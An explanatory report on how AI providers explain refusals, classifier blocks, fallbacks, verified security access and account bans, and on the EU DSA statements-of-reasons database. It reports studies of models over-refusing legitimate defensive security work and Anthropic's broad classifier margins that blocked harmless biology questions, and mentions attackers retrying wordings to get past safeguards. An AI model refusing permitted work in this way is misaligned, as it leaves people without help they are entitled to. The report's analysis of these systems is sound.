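| reasoning_extraction | Copying the model's internal reasoning into its answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Another area of the usage policy | No |
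| null (no category) | Not stated | No |

Both versions use null, an empty value, for the category and explanation when a refusal fits none of the named categories. Anthropic describes this as a permanent value, so developers should not expect a reason to appear later. According to Anthropic's June billing guide, refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier both appear as "refusal", and the category shows which classifier blocked the request. Someone who receives a null may therefore not know whether the model or a classifier refused.

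A named category can also leave out some of the reasons for the rule. The developer guide explains "frontier_llm" by the ban in Anthropic's commercial terms on building competing models. The system card also gave the risk of speeding up AI development, and the company's spokesperson added national security. A university researcher could show that she is not building a competing product without resolving the other two concerns.

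### One refusal, field by field

Anthropic's guide includes a sample refusal from Fable 5. The table leaves out two fields that only label the response as a message from the assistant.

| Field | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| id | A string of letters and numbers | Identifies this response |
| model | claude-fable-5 | Fable 5 declined, and no other model answered |
| content | Empty | The user received no part of an answer |
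| stop_reason | refusal | The system declined the request; it did not break down |
| stop_details: category | cyber | The classifier for cyber harm was responsible |
| stop_details: explanation | "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." | The category, written out as a sentence |
| usage | 412 input tokens, 0 output tokens | The refusal came before the model wrote anything |

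Suppose the network administrator who asked about a flaw in her mail server was using a chatbot built on Fable 5, and the chatbot's developer showed her this whole message. If she had instead asked about something unrelated, such as email etiquette, she could point out that the category was wrong.

To argue that her actual question was harmless, she would need to know the rule behind the category. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list classes patch management, fixing known flaws and questions about historical ones as benign. It classes writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) as "high-risk dual use", meaning that both attackers and defenders do it and it could cause serious harm. She could use the list to argue that she wanted to know whether to take a server offline and had not asked for an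 exploit.

She still could not tell which words triggered the classifier, how close her request was to being allowed or which version of the rules applied. She might not have written the text that caused the refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A server log she attached could have triggered the classifier, but the message does not identify the source.

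If the administrator did ask for a demonstration of the exploit, Fable 5 would block the request even if she proved that she manages the server. Anthropic acknowledges that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authority, but Fable 5 blocks all of it until the company has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. She would have to apply to a separate verification programme.

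Anthropic gives much more practical guidance for the "reasoning_extraction" category. It lists typical causes of refusals, such as asking the model to fill in a "scratchpad" section before its answer, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. If a reworded request still fails, the user can contact support with the request's identifier. Anthropic can be this specific because it offers a summary of the model's reasoning as an approved way to get much of what the user wants. Similar advice about exploits would help an attacker with the next attempt.

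### What a fallback shows and hides

In Claude's own apps, fallback is on by default, and the user sees a notice and the name of the model that wrote the answer. If users turn fallback off, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. Developers using the API receive only the refusal unless they set up fallback themselves.

In June, if Fable 5 declined a request and Opus 4.8 answered it as a fallback, the developer could see that the model had changed but not why. Anthropic has since added a "trigger" field that gives the category of the original refusal, although not the explanation. The response also lists every attempt, with the model and the number of tokens used.

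A mistaken flag can also affect later answers. Anthropic's apps keep using the fallback model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. On the API, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those answers carry no "trigger" field, because the requests never reached Fable 5. A developer has to use the model's name and the list of attempts to detect the change.

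The switch could also be hard to find in Claude Code. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded fallbacks in a log separate from the answers. People testing Fable 5 had to search that log to avoid crediting Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 had done.

Fallback makes a false positive less harmful, since the administrator may still get a good explanation of the flaw from Opus. But it also gives her less reason to report the mistake. A user who gets a slightly weaker answer may never find out what Fable 5 would have written.

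### Why some refusals cost money

In June, a refusal before any output was free and did not count towards the customer's rate limit, the maximum number of requests or tokens allowed in a given time. Every refusal now counts towards that limit, and Anthropic charges the normal price for refusals in three categories. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker who tries thousands of wordings will receive many refusals.

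Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, the same as Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At that price, a 412-token request in a billed category would cost about 0.4 cents, and 100,000 of them would cost about $412. A well-funded attacker could easily afford that, so the rate limit may be a greater obstacle than the price.

Honest users also pay for mistaken refusals, which is why Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures few false positives. It describes these categories as having low volumes of false positives in its developer guide, but the lowest rates in its help page. These measures can give different results. If 300 of 1,000 refusals in one category are mistaken, and 5,000 of 100,000 in another, the first category has far fewer mistakes, but 30% of its refusals are wrong, compared with 5% in the second.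 Neither document gives the figures, so customers cannot check whether most charges are for correct refusals.

The result also depends on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a block on content outside the restricted subjects, which include virology. If a vaccine researcher asks a harmless virology question and the classifier blocks it, Anthropic can count the block as correct and charge for the request.

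### The safety margin and the August retuning

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin protects against missed threats and jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. Someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards will often get answers only to the harmless requests in the margin.

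Anthropic gives the example of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government imposed export controls after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended the model from June 12 to July 1. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

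The margin makes an individual objection less likely to succeed. Even if the administrator proved that her question was harmless, and Anthropic agreed that most questions like it are, the classifier would still have worked as the company intended, so she would have to persuade Anthropic to narrow the margin for everyone.

Anthropic later relaxed its limits on biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, and even basic questions could trigger a fallback to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" got an answer from the weaker model the day after the launch. The same question later received a normal response.

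For a larger update in August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now get help from Fable 5 with far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and health professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

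If the mix of questions stayed the same, at least 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic later decided to allow. This is strong evidence that the original restriction was very broad. The figure does not show how many of the remaining 15 are mistakes. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement does not give the share of harmful requests it misses.

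### Reporting a mistaken flag

Users of Claude's apps can report a mistaken block through "Send feedback". Anthropic also publishes an email address for comments on its cybersecurity safeguards. Security researchers can report jailbreaks that the classifiers missed through a programme on HackerOne.

Anthropic says that reports of mistaken blocks help it narrow the safeguards, but it does not promise to reconsider the individual request or reply with a decision. A report is therefore feedback rather than a formal appeal, which would require someone to decide the administrator's case. It may improve the classifier for later users without helping her, and she needs her answer tonight.

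For a quicker result, Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again, which it says often helps. Attackers looking for a gap in the safeguards also edit and retry, and Anthropic bills for refusals in three categories to make this more expensive. An honest user may therefore have to pay for each failed attempt in those categories.

### What applies to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing in Anthropic's products produced about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false positives, but looser safeguards would also reduce the number of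 blocks.

Fallback to another model is still visible in Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, and that API customers still have to configure fallback themselves. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. The five refusal categories and the billing rules in the November developer guide probably apply to 5.2 too, but the guide names Fable 5 and 5.1, not 5.2.

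Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has also taken a different approach to AI research by limiting Fable 5.2's gains in certain skills during training. These skills include improving the design of language models and writing faster code for AI chips. In those areas, Fable 5.2 performs roughly as well as the cheaper Opus 5.5.

Anthropic trained this limit into the model instead of checking each request against it, so there are no flags to report or refusals to explain. A student still cannot tell from one poor answer whether the limit caused it. But Anthropic has disclosed the limit, and it does not depend on how a classifier labels her purpose, so she can compare the model with others on the same task and choose between them. If she thinks the limit is wrong, she has to challenge Anthropic's decision about how to train the model.

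## Verified access and suspended accounts

A gate that checks only the network administrator's question cannot establish whether she runs the mail server she is asking about, because an attacker could also claim to run it. AI companies have therefore begun to make decisions about people as well as requests. They relax the gates for users who prove their identity and occupation, and close the accounts of users they believe have broken the rules.

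### Defenders who say they have permission

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from people defending computer systems. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

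The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorised, for example by mentioning being on the defending "blue team", compared with 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

The evidence that these statements did harm is weaker than the evidence that they didn't help. Part of the fall in refusals may be due to chance, because the researchers rewrote prompts that a model had already refused, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a statement of authorisation, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten such prompts. The program that counted refusals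 also overcounted them. It found refusals in 50% of replies in a sample where human labellers found them in 35%.

Distrusting such statements is also reasonable. Only about 5% of the students' prompts included one, so if attackers included a false one in 20% of their requests, its presence would raise the odds of an attack about fourfold. The statements are easy to type, and attackers would soon copy any that worked. A passport or an entry in a professional register is much harder to fake, but somebody has to check it in advance and record the result on the account.

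### Anthropic's three tiers

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes verified access as a middle option between giving everyone a model with strong hacking skills and restricting it to a small closed group. Anthropic's version had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a reply |
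|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews these with the US government |

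Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can offer one piece of public evidence, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent client reference or redacted report.

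The administrator's employer could apply for Defense Access. The answer would come too late for tonight's decision but might come in time for the next flaw. Approval would loosen the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not on Fable, and only for work on the employer's own systems. Security work for clients needs a separate approval. Anthropic also requires members without an exemption to let it retain their data to look for misuse.

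The firm Fintable received Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) in September, under the earlier single-level programme. In the email, Anthropic says it will no longer block basic test attacks and similar work by default, but only for one account number and the uses the firm described. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or revoke the approval, and still blocks activities such as developing ransomware. If a block looks mistaken, the firm can fill in a form and Anthropic's staff will review that block. Anthropic doesn't promise such a review to ordinary users who report a mistaken flag, so verification also gave Fintable a better way to object.

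### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* reported the launch of two tiers in August 2026: Daybreak Blue for defensive work, and Daybreak Red for authorised test attacks and research into flaws. Only organisations can apply for Red.

Individuals who want Blue must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. Organisations apply through OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form, where they describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. The form acknowledges that these checks will not prevent all misuse.

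Approval has no effect until Daybreak is on. In an organisation, an administrator must first enable it, and it must then be active for each request. Even then, OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue members. An individual who wants fewer refusals must therefore use an older model such as GPT-6 Sol, whereas Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2.

### What unsuccessful applicants learn

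Anthropic emails its decisions. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page lists five general factors that may explain a refusal: the nature of the organisation's work, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, the legal environment it operates in, who its customers are, and the tier it applied for. A firm can send better documents if the first ones did not match its name, but it can do little if Anthropic turned it down because a government might force it to hand over access.

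A firm given a reason code naming one of the five factors would know whether to try again. A front company would also learn which part of its story had failed, although a label as broad as "legal environment" would not help it much in inventing a better one.

Anthropic said in an earlier version of *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. The current version lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days, and recommends this especially to those whose circumstances have changed or who have stronger evidence. Reapplying is a poor remedy for an applicant who sent all their evidence the first time if Anthropic misjudged it.

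OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Applicants can try again only if the system offers another attempt. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and then seeing a message that OpenAI either could not verify the researcher's identity or considered the account ineligible. The message did not specify which. Anthropic's programme had approved the researcher instantly. A member of OpenAI's staff replied that the process did not support retries or appeals, although the page kept prompting the researcher to retry.

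The researcher suspected a software fault, but the thread does not show whether that was right. OpenAI has separately acknowledged a technical error in its verification of individual Blue members. It removed access from the affected accounts, apologised and told their owners to apply again, without guaranteeing approval.

OpenAI gives clearer reasons when a member no longer meets a simple requirement, such as having a security key. The notice says the member's security settings or plan no longer qualify, and the eligibility page shows what to fix before applying again.

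### Benefits and costs of verification

Suppose a reviewer spends two hours on an application, and the approved tester then sends 10,000 requests in a year that the ordinary gate would have blocked. That averages less than a second of review per request, and the reviewer has much better evidence than any of the prompts contains. The tester also avoids thousands of false positives.

A reviewer's mistake lasts as long as a correct decision. If the reviewer approves an attacker, the attacker may have looser safeguards for a year. If the reviewer refuses a defender, the defender keeps running into blocks that a colleague with the same job never sees. A thief who takes over a verified account also gets its permissions, which is why both companies set security rules for members' accounts.

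Some refusals are hard to undo. The user ryanlldridge wrote on OpenAI's forum that, in a separate check for organisations that use OpenAI's API, they had sent a screen capture of an identity document instead of a photograph of it. A reply confirmed that this can cause a rejection, and that a rejected organisation can lose the chance to try again.

Applicants also give up some privacy before they know the result. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* (August 2025), a developer describes sending identity documents to Persona, the company that checks them for OpenAI. Persona confirmed the documents, but OpenAI still refused access and gave no reason. Successful applicants to Anthropic's programme give up more privacy, because Anthropic retains data that may describe unfixed flaws in their systems.

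The requirements favour established organisations in supported countries. A student from the cyber defence competition could apply to Anthropic alone, but only with a paid plan and only for the lowest tier. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers avoid these requirements if they use models without safeguards.

Verification still looks worthwhile for people who do a lot of security work, because a gate based only on text cannot reliably recognise them. The companies' handling of refusals is harder to defend. When Fable 5 refuses a single prompt, the developer is usually told the category of the refusal. An applicant rejected by OpenAI may not be told one, even though that decision can affect every later security request. Applications are far rarer than prompts, so providing a short reason and a second reviewer would add little to the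 cost of the system.

### Suspended accounts

A suspension stops a user's harmless work along with anything that broke the rules. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic finds violations with classifiers built from its Claude models, among other methods. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeatedly violating the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and violating the terms of service. Banned users can log in to reach an appeal form and, in many cases, download their data.

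OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users of the details and reasons when it acts against them. Users can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI "may reassess" the decision.

NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once in April 2026. Anthropic said in its notice that automated systems had detected many signals of policy violations and that its team had reviewed them, but it did not name the policy or describe the signals. Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, complained on X, and Anthropic later restored the accounts. Molina called the suspension an apparent false positive and credited his public complaint for the reversal. If he is right that it was an error, the human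 review mentioned in the notice failed to catch it.

In *Меня заблокировали в Claude* ("I got blocked in Claude"), a writer for the Russian technology site AppleInsider.ru says that Anthropic paused their account on October 1, 2026, for "unusual activity". The writer had always connected from Finland and paid with an Uzbek card, and Anthropic supports both countries. Without knowing what was unusual, the writer could only describe the situation in general terms. Anthropic rejected the appeal in less than three days and called the decision final. This is only the writer's version, and Anthropic may have had evidence that the writer did not know about.

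### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest totals, which cover the first half of 2026. The older figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and a later archived edition. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
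|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more generously or begun to ban different kinds of account, and the totals are consistent with all three. The reversal share is also not an error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned.

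Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason, and many may be unrelated to harmful prompts. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (on Anthropic's income from people who break its access rules) lists reselling access and using Claude from unsupported countries as violations. One operator can also hold many accounts. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that Anthropic linked more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies.

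The 3.5% appeal rate partly depends on how many of the banned accounts were fakes whose owners never appealed. If 90% were, for example, all the appeals would have come from the other 1.14 million accounts. About 35% of those 1.14 million would have appealed, and Anthropic would have restored 3.7% of the 1.14 million, compared with 0.37% of all 11.4 million banned accounts.

The totals also omit how long appeals took and how many were still pending at the end of June. If 100,000 were pending, Anthropic had reversed about 14% of the appeals it had decided. It is unclear whether a case like Belo's counts as one ban or more than 60. Anthropic does not report how many people it turned down for the Cyber Verification Program.

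OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, highlights government requests and child safety reports but gives no overall totals for bans or appeals. The company publishes complaint figures for the European Union in separate data files. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts some warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figures include people who never lost access. The company may also record several actions against one piece of content.

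## Statements of reasons for content removal in the European Union

When Anthropic suspended Belo's accounts, it mentioned policy violations but did not name the policy. In the European Union, a social network that removes a post or closes an account must give more detail. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, requires companies that store users' content to send the affected user a statement of reasons. Social networks and other online platforms, except small firms, must also send a copy without personal data to a public database.

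The European Union's system is the largest trial so far of requiring reasons for decisions made at high volume. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows about 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over 180 days, or roughly 245 a second. Platforms describe 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

### The parts of a statement

Article 17 of the DSA, in the final text published by the Council of the EU, covers hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request. The company must send the user a statement of reasons when it restricts something because it considers the user's information illegal or contrary to its terms. The restriction may be removing or demoting content, stopping payments, or suspending the user's account or all or part of the service. The company need not send a statement if it has no contact details for the user,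 if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material (in effect, spam), or if it is obeying an official order to remove illegal content.

Suppose the network administrator posts a warning on a social network about the flaw in her mail server. She includes a few lines of code that let other people test their own servers. A classifier mistakes the code for malware, and the social network removes the post. The last column of the table gives imagined wording for a good notice.

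| Element | What the company must tell her | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | What it did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long | "We have permanently removed your post throughout the EU." |
| Facts | The facts it relied on, including, where relevant, whether somebody had reported the post | "The post contains code that takes control of a mail server. Nobody reported it." |
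| Automation | Whether software found the post or took part in the decision | "Software found the post and decided to remove it." |
| Ground | The law or term it relied on, and why the post falls under it | "Section 4 of our rules bans malware, which includes code that takes control of other people's computers." |
| Redress | How she can challenge the decision | "You can complain to us, use a dispute body or go to court." |

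With this notice, she could reply that her code only checks for the flaw and takes control of nothing.

A template can cover the restriction, the use of automation and the means of redress. The facts and the explanation of the ground for the decision are harder to produce at scale because they depend on the post. Article 17 says the information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and must let the user make effective use of the means of redress. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that this standard has no benchmark or interpretive guidance, so the companies decide how much detail is enough.

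Article 17 also covers only restrictions. If the classifier had approved a post with real malware, nobody would have received a statement. Article 16 partly fills this gap by letting anyone report content they consider illegal. The company must then tell the person who reported it what it decided and how to challenge the decision.

### From the classifier to the database

The database has a row for each statement. Platforms fill in some fields from fixed lists and others as free text. They choose the category of the violation from 17 values, of which 14 name a type of harmful or illegal content and three cover everything else. Two optional fields hold additional categories and more specific labels. The administrator's removal might leave the following traces.

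| Fact | Platform's own systems | Her notice | Database row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the post | Yes | She knows what she wrote | No |
| Her identity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type of restriction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule and explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often in general terms |
| Use of automation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dates of the post and the removal | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Language of the post | Probably | She knows it | No duty to report it |
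| Classifier's score and version | Probably | Not expressly required | No |

A researcher can use the row to count malware removals, compare platforms and measure how quickly they act. The researcher cannot check whether this removal was right, because the row neither contains the code nor links to it. Leaving these out protects the administrator's privacy, but it also means that researchers cannot tell from such rows how many removals were mistaken.

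*Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement of reasons the most developed existing type of record with prescribed content for single decisions. But the database copy is not a full decision record, because a later reviewer would need to get the post from the platform or the administrator to judge the case.

### The first studies of the database

The database opened in September 2023. In an early study, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs examined 156 million statements from two months. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) cites this study among those that found a contradiction in how X, formerly Twitter, reported its moderation. X described its moderation in the database as entirely manual, but acknowledged in its own reports that it used automated tools.

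In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) studied a ten-day sample of statements from all platforms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* reports their finding that over 99.8% of the statements cited the platform's terms, not the law, as the ground for the decision. Citing the terms spares a platform the work of explaining why a post is illegal. It also makes it hard to tell from the database how much illegal content platforms remove, because a post can break both the law and the terms.

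A longer audit by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) covered 353 million statements that the eight largest social networks submitted in the first 100 days. The platforms formally complied with the rules but left out many optional details. The audit also found contradictions between the statements and the platforms' own transparency reports. Facebook and Instagram, for example, reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but did not mark their statements as fully automated.

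Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements from the same eight platforms, covering September 25, 2023, to January 25, 2024. The platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and applied 99% of them uniformly across the EU and its partner countries in the European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported decisions limited to particular countries. Automated decisions were faster than manual ones and less often limited to certain countries.

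No single notice could have shown this pattern. The administrator would learn from hers that the network had removed her post throughout the EU, but not that nearly all its removals applied EU-wide. The finding matters because national laws on speech differ, so a platform that applies one set of terms everywhere may remove posts in countries where they are legal.

### What changed by the 2024 European elections

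To see whether these problems faded over time, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 days with the 100 days up to October 31, 2024. The platforms gave "scope of platform service" as the category in an average of 42.68% of statements in the first period and 41.04% in the second. This label covers rules on age, location, language, banned goods and nudity, so readers learn little from it about what was wrong with a post. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less in the second period, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more.

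All eight platforms filled in the required fields. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never used the optional ones, and the other four used only a few, in a small fraction of statements. X still described 99% of its decisions as manual, yet reported acting on the same day users posted the content. Most of that content was synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard for people to detect quickly in large numbers.

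The same study used 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 to look for changes around the European Parliament elections in June. Platforms had told the Commission they were taking special measures, such as closer monitoring and dedicated teams. With one exception, the researchers found no clear change in the number or speed of removals that they could link to the elections.

That exception was on LinkedIn, which removed an unusual number of comments on September 11 and gave "negative effects on civic discourse or elections" as the category. Users had posted the comments about 45 days earlier. The researchers could connect this spike with the elections because LinkedIn had chosen a specific label. They could not establish such a link for any of the seven other large spikes they examined. For example, a surge at TikTok on May 10 came from mass suspensions of accounts that TikTok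 said operated outside the platform's intended use, a description that could cover almost any conduct.

Despite the study's findings, the platforms may have acted. A platform can add staff, slow the spread of rumours or promote official information without restricting any particular post, and none of this requires a statement. But the Commission could not have used the database to check whether most of the platforms had kept their promises.

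### Harmonised reports from 2026

The DSA also requires companies to publish moderation totals at least once a year. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must do so twice a year. Companies used to report in different formats and categories. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first round of reports in a standard, machine-readable format, due at the end of February. The categories now match those in the database, so researchers can check a platform's totals against its individual statements.

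*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports this check for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements. The table compares the numbers of actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
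| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Trujillo and colleagues say the two columns should in principle agree. Some of the gap may be lawful, because companies have to count spam removals in their reports but need not send statements about them. That could explain part of the shortfall at YouTube or LinkedIn, but it is a poor explanation for X, which has submitted statements only about illegal content since the database opened. If any of X's 20.9 million other actions needed a statement, the database is missing the public copy.

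Inconsistent labels can also produce a mismatch. In its statements, Snapchat attributes 1.76 million actions to reports from ordinary users, but in its transparency report it attributes only 2,961 to them. Snapchat may have labelled the same actions as responses to users in the statements and as its own initiative in the report. That would account for less than a tenth of the 19 million actions missing from its row in the table.

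Some statements also arrived late. The DSA requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay", and LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted theirs on the day of the decision. The median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X.

The discrepancies in reported automation may affect users more directly. Facebook and Instagram again marked no statement as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automated moderation. Pinterest described 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated, while its report showed very high levels of full automation. If the notices sent to users contain the same information as the database, many users may have wrongly believed that a human took part in the decision. Platforms may also interpret "fully automated" differently, and Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission define it more precisely.

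The new reports also include measures of accuracy, which give some information about the posts that platforms leave up. Facebook reports accuracy of 100% after rounding, precision of 96% (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) and recall of 52% (the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches). These figures are compatible if violations are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 posts break the rules. The system would catch 52 of them, miss 48 and wrongly flag about two harmless posts, so about 99.95% of its decisions would be correct, which rounds to 100%.

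Comparisons between platforms are less reliable. YouTube reports recall of 0.15% for ordinary content and 99.96% for advertisements. The difference may come from how YouTube counts, since it would have little reason to run a system that missed nearly every violation. The Commission also asked for these measures in all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram supplied the full set.

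### Empty formality or useful evidence

Critics can point out that platforms have produced billions of statements but given few useful reasons. The most common violation listed on the database's home page is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The share of statements in the vaguest category barely changed in the first year, and researchers could connect only one of eight major spikes with an election. Outsiders may be unable to tell what a platform removed or why, even when it has filled in every required field.

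Papaevangelou and Votta take a more favourable view. They acknowledge the missing data on language and the inconsistent reporting, but argue that the database lets researchers and civil society groups observe platforms in ways they could not before. Their best evidence is that 99% of decisions applied across Europe. X's case also supports their argument. Researchers discovered its contradictions by comparing public records, and Tessa and colleagues say that X's lack of transparency was one reason for the formal proceedings the Commission opened in December 2023.

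The two sides are partly judging different uses of the database. It works fairly well for questions that researchers can answer by counting, such as when, where and how often a platform acts. It works badly for finding out why a platform acted, because the answer depends on the two elements that a template cannot supply. More statements of the same kind will not solve this, but a few more required fields might, since the LinkedIn spike shows how much one specific label can add.

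Even the counts need checking. Trujillo and colleagues gave X's data 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score, but gave its transparency report 4.67, tied for the highest. A researcher who used only the database would get a badly distorted picture of X. The harmonised reports make such distortions easier to find, but the platform supplies both sets of figures, so they could agree and still be wrong.

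Some researchers have used language models to match vague statements of reasons with the most relevant clause in a platform's terms. This may help a user or researcher find the rule that probably applied. But the clause is the model's guess, and the platform may have removed the post for another reason.

The critics' evidence is also limited because their studies examine database rows, and the notices that users receive may be more specific. The administrator's notice could quote her code, for example, while the public copy leaves it out. To learn whether Article 17 helps people contest mistakes, researchers would have to compare real notices with the posts they concern and see what users did next.

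### Whether Article 17 covers a chatbot's refusal

A chatbot originally refused to answer the administrator, and the Commission has only partly settled how the DSA applies to chatbots. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first such decision about an AI chatbot, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing the service's risks. The Commission's announcement does not mention refusals or Article 17.

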